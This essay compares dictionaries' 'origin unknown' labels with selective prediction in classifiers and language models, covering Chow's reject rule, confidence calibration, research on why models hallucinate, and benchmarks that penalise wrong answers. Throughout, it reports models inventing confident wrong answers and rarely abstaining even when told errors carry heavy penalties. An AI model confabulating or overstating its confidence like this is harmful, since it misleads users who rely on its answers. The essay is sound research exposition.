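In 2024 Liberman published *Origin Uncertain*, a book for general readers about some seventy words, based on his weekly blog. McIntyre (2024), in *In the beginning was a word*, compares it to a collection of detective stories in which no case is solved. After four pages on "finger", he reports, Liberman announced that they were back where they had started. A reader who only wanted to know where "finger" comes from could have learned as much from a dictionary entry that said "origin unknown".

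But "origin unknown" can also be over-abstention, since a reader may want to know what scholars have ruled out. Someone who sees only that label at "heifer" may find the "high-stepper" explanation elsewhere and believe it. A researcher can't tell from the label whether the problem is hopeless or has a good solution in an old journal, and may spend months repeating somebody else's work, as happened with "cocktail".

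The label can also hide whose proposals the editors considered. Johnson (2002), in *Unacknowledged African Origins of U.S. English Usage*, checked whether leading American dictionaries mentioned African origins for 26 words that Winifred Vass had traced to African languages. When an entry for such a word gives only "origin unknown", readers can't tell whether the editors rejected the African etymology or had never seen it.

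An editor can avoid these problems by withholding a verdict and reporting the main candidates. The OED's revised entry for "girl" does this, and Quinion describes it as a good account of the competing theories, with references for further research that include Liberman's work. In *The level of our expertise* (Oxford University Press), Liberman suggests an even shorter entry for "baffle". He calls the word imitative and leaves open only whether it was native or borrowed, since similar words were in use all over Western Europe.

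Printing a list of candidates gives each of them some authority too, so an entry should include the main objection to each one. For "heifer", a dictionary could print:

> Origin uncertain. Old English *heahfore*. The first part may mean "enclosure" (compare dialect *heckfore* and Dutch *hokkeling*, from *hok*, "pen"), but the second is obscure. The common explanation "high-stepper" is unlikely.

This takes about thirty words, compared with about four pages in Liberman's dictionary. An editor who disagreed with him about the suffix could still print it.

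## Selective prediction: when a classifier should withhold its answer

Dictionary editors print "origin unknown" when the evidence for every theory is too weak, but they don't publish a numerical threshold for that decision. Engineers who designed machines to read printed text needed one. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, C. K. Chow (1957) considered a machine that reads characters distorted by poor printing or equipment noise and can either identify each character or reject it. Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome and worked out which decisions had the lowest expected penalty. He also considered a version in which the machine rejects a fixed share of the characters and must make as few errors as possible on the rest.

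A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as letters of the alphabet, and a reject option is its ability to decline to answer. Researchers now often call this subject selective classification, or selective prediction when the answers aren't limited to fixed categories.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −*L*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

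*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If errors carry no penalty, the system should always answer. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (*L* = 1), the system should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% for *L* = 3 and 90% for *L* = 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use versions of this scoring to train language models.

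Researchers often write the rule with penalties instead of scores. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8 and corresponds to *L* = 4. The classifier should then answer whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, so it can follow the rule without knowing *p* exactly, as long as it can tell which side of the threshold *p* is on.

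*L* depends on how much harm an error does, and the rule doesn't determine it. Liberman's remark that no etymology is preferable to a wrong one is true for any *L* above zero, so an editor can't use it to decide whether to require a 55% chance of being right or a 95% chance.

### Ten etymologies and the risk–coverage curve

Suppose a system proposes etymologies for ten words, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Assume these confidences are calibrated, so that 90% of the etymologies with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and so on. The confidences add up to 6.7, so if the system prints all ten etymologies, we should expect 6.7 to be right and 3.3 to be wrong, an error rate of 33%.

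With a threshold of 0.75, it prints only the first five. Its coverage, the share of questions that it answers, is now 50%. The five confidences add up to 4.5, so it should expect half an error in five answers. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is therefore 10%. Other thresholds give other combinations:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Expected total score if *L* = 3 |
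|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | −3.2 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 28% | −1.0 |
| 0.35 | 80% | 22.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 60% | 13% | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 7.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.92 | 20% | 5% | 1.6 |

Plotting the middle two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The penalty for an error determines which point on the curve is best but does not change the curve itself. For *L* = 3, the total score is highest at a threshold of 0.75, as Chow's rule predicts.

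An editor who can't quantify the harm of an error can instead set a limit on selective risk and answer as many questions as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. In the example, a 10% limit yields the same five etymologies, and a 5% limit yields only two.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) develop a general theory of the trade-off between risk and coverage in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that chooses an answer and one that determines whether to give it. They ask how much coverage is possible if the classifier must never be wrong. Their classifier starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It discards every rule that conflicts with the training examples and answers only when all the remaining rules agree.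 It can't make an error because the correct rule always remains.

This classifier rejects fewer inputs as the number of training examples grows, provided the number of candidate rules is finite. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no general guarantee is possible with infinitely many rules, and in some cases the classifier has to reject everything. An etymologist could use the same policy by printing only what all the remaining theories have in common, such as the fact that "ocean" came from Greek. But an etymologist can't assume that somebody has already proposed the correct theory, so the remaining theories could all agree and still be wrong.

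In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to networks that classify images. Such a network gives each category a positive number, with the numbers adding up to 1, and they used the largest as a confidence score. They needed only that predictions with higher scores be right more often, not that the score be a true probability. Their method tests thresholds on images with known answers, looking for one that gives high coverage while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability.

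On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the network was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With its error rate limited to 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. On the larger ImageNet, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, while answering almost 60% of the images. An ImageNet answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. These guarantees assume that new images come from the same source as the sample used to choose the threshold.

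### Adding "probably" to the choice

A reject option allows only an answer or an abstention, but a dictionary editor can also write "probably". The scoring can include this if a hedged answer earns less when it is right and loses less when it is wrong. Suppose "probably" scores 0.5 if the etymology is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, while an unqualified etymology still scores 1 or −3:

| Label | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score | Best when *p* is |
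|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.5 |
| "Probably" | 0.5 | −0.5 | *p* − 0.5 | From 0.5 to about 0.83 |
| No qualifier | 1 | −3 | 4*p* − 3 | Above about 0.83 |

The upper boundary is the point where 4*p* − 3 equals *p* − 0.5, which is five-sixths. Of the ten etymologies, four would have no qualifier, three would have "probably" and three would be "unknown". The expected total rises from 3.0 to 3.4. The etymology with a confidence of 0.8 gains a "probably", and the ones at 0.7 and 0.6, which the two-way rule withheld, now appear with the same qualifier.

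A hedge helps only if it reduces the penalty by a larger proportion than the reward. If "probably" scored 0.5 when right and −1.5 when wrong, half the unqualified scores, its expected score would also be half as large. The editor would have no reason to use it, because an unqualified answer would be better above 0.75 and "unknown" would be better below it.

More labels can be added in the same way. If "perhaps" scored 0.2 when right and −0.1 when wrong, it would be the best label for probabilities of being right between about 0.33 and 0.57, and the range for "probably" would start at about 0.57 instead of 0.5. A dictionary could then reasonably label an etymology "perhaps" even if it had less than an even chance of being right.

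The example treats "unknown" as an abstention. For "dog", however, "origin unknown" is the correct answer and should score 1. To distinguish an abstention from a correct answer of "origin unknown", a system would need a separate estimate of the probability that scholars haven't established the word's origin.

### Measuring a language model's confidence

Chow's rule requires an estimate of *p*. This differs from the probability that a language model assigns to its text, because a false sentence can also have a high probability. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) groups the methods for estimating confidence into three families. One uses the probabilities of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Another uses a confidence level written in the model's output, in words or numbers, and the third uses the agreement among several answers to the same question.

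Researchers test both whether a score is calibrated and how well it ranks answers. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

**Token probabilities** require access to the model's internal numbers, which developers often don't provide for their strongest models. These probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. With only the question before the answer, the average token score was 0.15 and the AUROC was 0.57. With the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, they were 0.73 and 0.76. A threshold chosen for one prompt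 would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, which was better than the token score with the first prompt and worse with the second. This may help explain why earlier comparisons of the two methods reached different conclusions.

A model can also be well calibrated on average and still choose false answers when no option is correct. In *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Ministral 3 14B was right 52% of the time with an average token confidence of 55%, but on control questions with no correct option, it chose a false answer 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 7%, partly because it nearly always chose "I don't know". Its high token probability was for that choice, so a system that treated it as confidence in a factual answer would be wrong.

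**Stated confidence** works with any model, since the user only has to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions included mathematics problems, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

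Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The best models were instead underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated about 25% confidence but were right more often. This wouldn't matter with a high confidence threshold for answering, but with a low one they would abstain too often.

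*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Brier scores partly reflect accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a Brier score equal to its error rate, so a more accurate model would look better calibrated even if neither expressed any doubt. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the best results in *ConfidenceBench*, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.173 if it had always stated 100% confidence. It actually scored 0.103, which means that its stated confidence carried information.

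Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89. These figures are rough because the quiz had only 34 underlying questions. Many smaller models barely vary their stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

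**Agreement between samples** takes more compute, because the model has to answer each question several times. It works well when the model's wrong answers vary between samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated these varied errors from errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varied errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC for token probabilities fell less, from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer varied errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

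*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation (0.20 to 0.59) between agreement and correctness. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, one model's answers were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, identifies that model as GPT-4.1 and warns that the 48% is imprecise because the data came from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version.

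Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning at length makes agreement less informative. Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, so he could compare the modes without changing the model. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter version were the same rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. The chance rose in all ten of his comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. On that set, taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but in both cases this removed about a quarter of the errors. A system that uses agreement to decide when to abstain must still handle the remaining errors, and with reasoning on, a larger share of them look like confident answers.

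A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also made a repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error. They improved detection by adding a classifier that uses a second model's internal activity. A second model would probably help less with a popular false etymology such as the "snob" story, since both models may have learned it from the same kinds of text.

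### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are wrong, other ways of choosing what to reject can work better. Suppose the system in the ten-word example is overconfident and gives eight of its etymologies probabilities above 0.75. It then prints eight instead of five, its selective risk rises from 10% to 22.5%, and its expected score falls from 3.0 to 0.8.

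If the system is more confident in its correct etymologies than in its wrong ones, raising the confidence threshold lets it withhold the wrong ones. This doesn't help when the system is more confident in a popular myth than in its correct answers, because it then withholds the correct answers first.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows that a model's confidence estimates can rank problems usefully even when they are badly calibrated. A model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10%. It solved 5% of those it had given a 50–59% chance and three of the eight it had given an 80–89% chance. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its estimates would have been a reasonable guide to which problems to try first.

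Used as probabilities, the model's estimates would have been a very poor guide to when to abstain. The model gave nine conjectures a chance of 80% or more and solved three. With *L* = 4, Chow's threshold is 0.8, so the model would have attempted all nine and scored 3 − 4 × 6 = −21. Abstaining on all of them would have scored 0.

A system can correct its confidence by comparing past scores with results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for Qwen3-14B. They asked the model whether each of its proposed answers was true and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as its confidence, a method known as P(True). They used 500 trivia questions with known answers to convert these scores into calibrated probabilities, which kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

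On average across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the uncorrected system answered 71% of new trivia questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. After the correction, it answered 20% and got 23% of those answers wrong. Under a scoring rule equivalent to Chow's, its average score went from worse than always abstaining to slightly better. Most of the corrected system's answers came at the 0.65 threshold. At 0.85, it answered only two of the 2,000 questions, because the original scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to justify more.

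The correction also failed on a different set of questions, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the answers should have been wrong, but 63% were, and the system would have scored better by never answering. The calibration that Terven and colleagues had learned from trivia didn't apply to the new questions.

Telling a model the threshold doesn't guarantee that it will abstain accordingly, either. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models from 2025 the penalty for an error, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with penalties as high as 100.

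Calibrating a model on etymologies requires words with known origins, which are mostly words like "friar" that have long written records and entries in many reference works. The model would then use the same calibration for obscure words, where it is more likely to make something up and where answers given with 0.8 confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time.

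## Why one-off facts and accuracy scoring lead models to guess

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials. All three were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain is one organization with these initials, but "I don't know" or a request for more context would also have been reasonable.

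Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use these answers to introduce a two-part explanation of confabulation. First, they prove that a well-calibrated model will come out of pretraining, when it learns to predict text, making mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, even if everything in its training text is true. Second, they explain why these mistakes survive later training. Developers have ways to reduce them, but most benchmarks count only right answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. The group posted a first version in September 2025 and published the paper in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

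### Generating text and recognizing valid text

The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. To make this difference precise, Kalai and colleagues relate writing text to the easier task of recognizing whether a text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the source of the training data and half are random errors, and a classifier has to label each item "valid" or "error".

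Any language model can take this test. The tester looks up the probability that the model assigns to each text and labels the text "valid" if that probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 relates the model's score on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
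- err_iiv is the share of items that the model mislabels on the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the probability that the same texts have in the training source.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. The only date it mislabels is the true one, but that date makes up half the test, so the model mislabels half the items. Doubling that rate gives the theorem's first term, 1. The second term is 1/364 if the true date is the only valid answer, and the third is zero because no date is above the cutoff. Subtracting both from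 1 gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 364/365.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in that text. δ is then 1, and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. So a pretrained model can avoid these errors, but only by being badly calibrated.

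Pretraining pushes models towards good calibration in this sense because it penalizes them for giving low probability to real text. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which the 2025 version reprints, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

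The theorem therefore doesn't make confabulation inevitable in finished chatbots. In an example from the 2025 version, a program answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never confabulates.

### One-off facts and Good–Turing estimation

The paper's best-known result concerns "arbitrary facts", such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and knowing one answer doesn't help with another. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

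The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ *s* − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are one-off facts, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a billion examples, perfect calibration and *s* = 20%, the bound for birthdays is 18.9%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. The authors also describe a calibrated method whose error rate, with a billion examples, would be no higher than about 20%.

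The share *s* counts training examples instead of distinct facts. If eight examples give Einstein's birthday and two others each give a different obscure person's birthday, *s* is 2 out of 10, although two of the three facts are one-offs.

The bound comes from a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Alan Turing devised it and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone copies out 1,000 words at random from a large body of text, and 300 of them occur only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next word has about a 30% chance of being new to the sample. If nearly every word had turned up several times, there would probably be few new ones left to find.

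In the same way, many one-off birthdays in the training data suggest that many other birthdays are missing from it. The model can still get the one-off facts right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a method that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and makes errors only on questions whose answers never appeared. The paper's proof, in the supplement, relies on the fact that training can't contain any information about those missing answers. They might as well be picked at random after training has finished, so no method can do better than chance on them.

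Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. Suppose that, for a certain type of question, the text contains an answer 70% of the time and "I don't know" the other 30%. A calibrated model will answer and abstain at the same rates, and when it answers a question it has never seen, it has to make up the answer.

Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and confabulation. But the theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts are random. When they aren't, a model can make fewer errors, because it can sometimes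 use a pattern to guess an answer it has never seen.

Some errors have other causes. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training data, yet models have often made up references. One suggested explanation is that neural networks are a poor way to store titles. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks instead of letters. A version that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted one. The theorem also doesn't cover falsehoods a model has learned from people, such as the ticket story about "posh", because it assumes the training text is all true.

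### A word attested once

Lexicographers also work with words that appear only once, such as Old English *docga*, "dog", which has a single surviving use outside place names. If a large share of the words in surviving Old English texts appear only once, a newly found manuscript will probably contain words that nobody has recorded. This is the same Good–Turing argument that applies to missing birthdays.

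But it works less well for words, because the surviving manuscripts aren't a random sample. An estimate based on them would be too low for informal words like "dog", which writers probably avoided.

A single example is also less reliable for an editor than the theorem assumes it is for a model. A scribe may have made a mistake or invented a word, as A. Brown argued about *heahfore*, the Old English form of "heifer". The editor can check the manuscript, but a trained model has only the parameters that its training text helped to set, not the text itself, so it can't look up whether a fact appeared once, many times or never.

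The analogy is weakest for etymologies, because they aren't arbitrary. An editor can use regular sound changes and related words to work out where a word came from, so even a word attested once may have a secure etymology if it is a compound of two familiar words. By contrast, nobody can infer a birthday that was never written down. The bound for one-off facts therefore doesn't apply directly to questions about word origins, though it may be a reasonable guide for details such as the year of a word's first attestation.

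Repetition also influences a model more than it would an etymologist. If fifty websites copy an etymology from the OED, the model gets fifty more examples to learn from, whereas an etymologist would count them as one opinion.

### Accuracy scoring makes guessing the best strategy

Further training after pretraining could teach models to abstain on questions they would otherwise get wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday and so has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

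The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

They also looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer.

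The claim that these scores cause models to guess is less well supported than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods, but they don't measure how much effect this has. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained often and was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older model.

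### A dictionary editor scored on accuracy

The same scoring would be bad for dictionaries. In a 1981 comparison, Sterling Eisiminger found 454 words for which Merriam's dictionary gave no origin but at least one other dictionary did. Suppose a rival publisher printed a guess for all 454 and 10% of the guesses were right. The rival would have about 45 more correct etymologies than Merriam and about 409 more false ones. With one point for each correct etymology and no penalty for errors, it would score about 45 points higher than Merriam. If each error also took away a point, it would score about 364 points lower.

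Nobody could do this scoring in practice, because words whose origins scholars haven't established have no answer key. Editors' incentives come from readers, reviewers and other scholars, who may object to a false etymology or, like Liberman, to an "origin unknown".

"Origin unknown" can also be the right answer. But in their argument about guessing, Kalai and colleagues assume that abstaining never earns a point. They mention a social bias benchmark, BBQ, in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to some questions. One such question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

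A test of etymologies would also need questions whose correct answer is "origin unknown", but accuracy scoring could encourage a different kind of guess on them. Suppose that "origin unknown" is the correct answer for 30% of the obscure words on a test. A model that knows nothing about a particular word may have only a 10% chance of guessing a specific origin correctly. Its best strategy is to answer "origin unknown", even for a word like "friar", whose history scholars have established. The model would then be making a claim about the state of scholarship only because that answer was the most likely to be marked correct.

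### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, "I don't know" might earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for each error, so under Chow's rule the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Similarly, the American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams.

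Other researchers had already used penalties for wrong answers, but usually without telling the model. Hidden penalties make models hard to compare, because a cautious model will do better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. The paper also recommends changing how existing benchmarks are scored, instead of adding specialized tests that developers can ignore.

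The researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which scoring methods would favour a simple way of reducing confabulation. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The researchers ran this with no scoring rule in the question and with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

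The table gives average scores without and with the consistency check. With a penalty of 0, the score is the same as accuracy.

| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
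| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check reduced every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. It also removed many errors, cutting GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14% and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, while one who used a penalty of 1 would adopt it.

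With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy, which rose by one or two points. But the check worked differently at a threshold of 0. The question there included an instruction always to make a best guess, so the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The accuracy gains therefore show that a stated rule lets a developer use one procedure when errors aren't penalized and another when they are. They don't show that a system can abstain more and still get more answers right.

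Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Of the two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini because it abstained, but with the same instruction it led by 21.8% to 20.2%.

But the models didn't adjust enough. With one exception, they abstained more at higher thresholds, yet with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence when they told models about penalties.

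This experiment involved no training. It is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which system looks best on a benchmark, but it can't show whether developers would build models that confabulate less if the benchmarks changed.

### Objections to the proposal

A model with a search engine can look up a birthday or an etymology, but it will still sometimes need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when that happens. Some questions, such as where "dog" comes from, also have no established answer to find.

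A harder problem is that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly in tests and still have no good default for someone who only asks where "posh" comes from. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't give numbers, so a developer must still choose a default.

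The scoring also has only three categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining), which is a serious limitation for etymology. A "perhaps" gets no separate credit, and neither does a less precise answer such as "of African origin". The paper describes this simplicity as deliberate and suggests that future evaluations handle hedged answers.

Another criticism is that tests of obscure facts are a poor guide to ordinary work, since a model that makes up obscure facts may still summarize a document well. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* raises this criticism but mostly rejects it. The point is fair for a general ranking of models, but it matters less to someone using a model as a dictionary, because people are more likely to look up a word's origin when the word is unfamiliar.

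### What leading models score when errors count

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so each error cancels out one correct answer and an abstention counts as zero. At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 4.8. A model that refused to answer anything would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the scoring.

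Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version is also harder, because the company removed questions that models had largely mastered.

The benchmark separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers instead of abstentions or partly correct answers. Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. Live in the Future mistakenly divided 86% by 57% to get 1.51 false answers for every correct one.

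The same arithmetic explains the order of the current leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. On accuracy alone, Fable would lead by nine points. With a three-point penalty for each error and the same answers, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

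The benchmark gives little credit for the kind of answer a dictionary might print. One example question in its grading instructions is who proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that suggests "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" without committing to either counts as not attempted, so it gets zero, the same as "I don't know". An entry for "heifer" that listed the main theories without choosing one would also get zero.

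### How far benchmarks have changed

Measures of hallucination have become more prominent. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index said that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted, but the *AI Index Report 2026* includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

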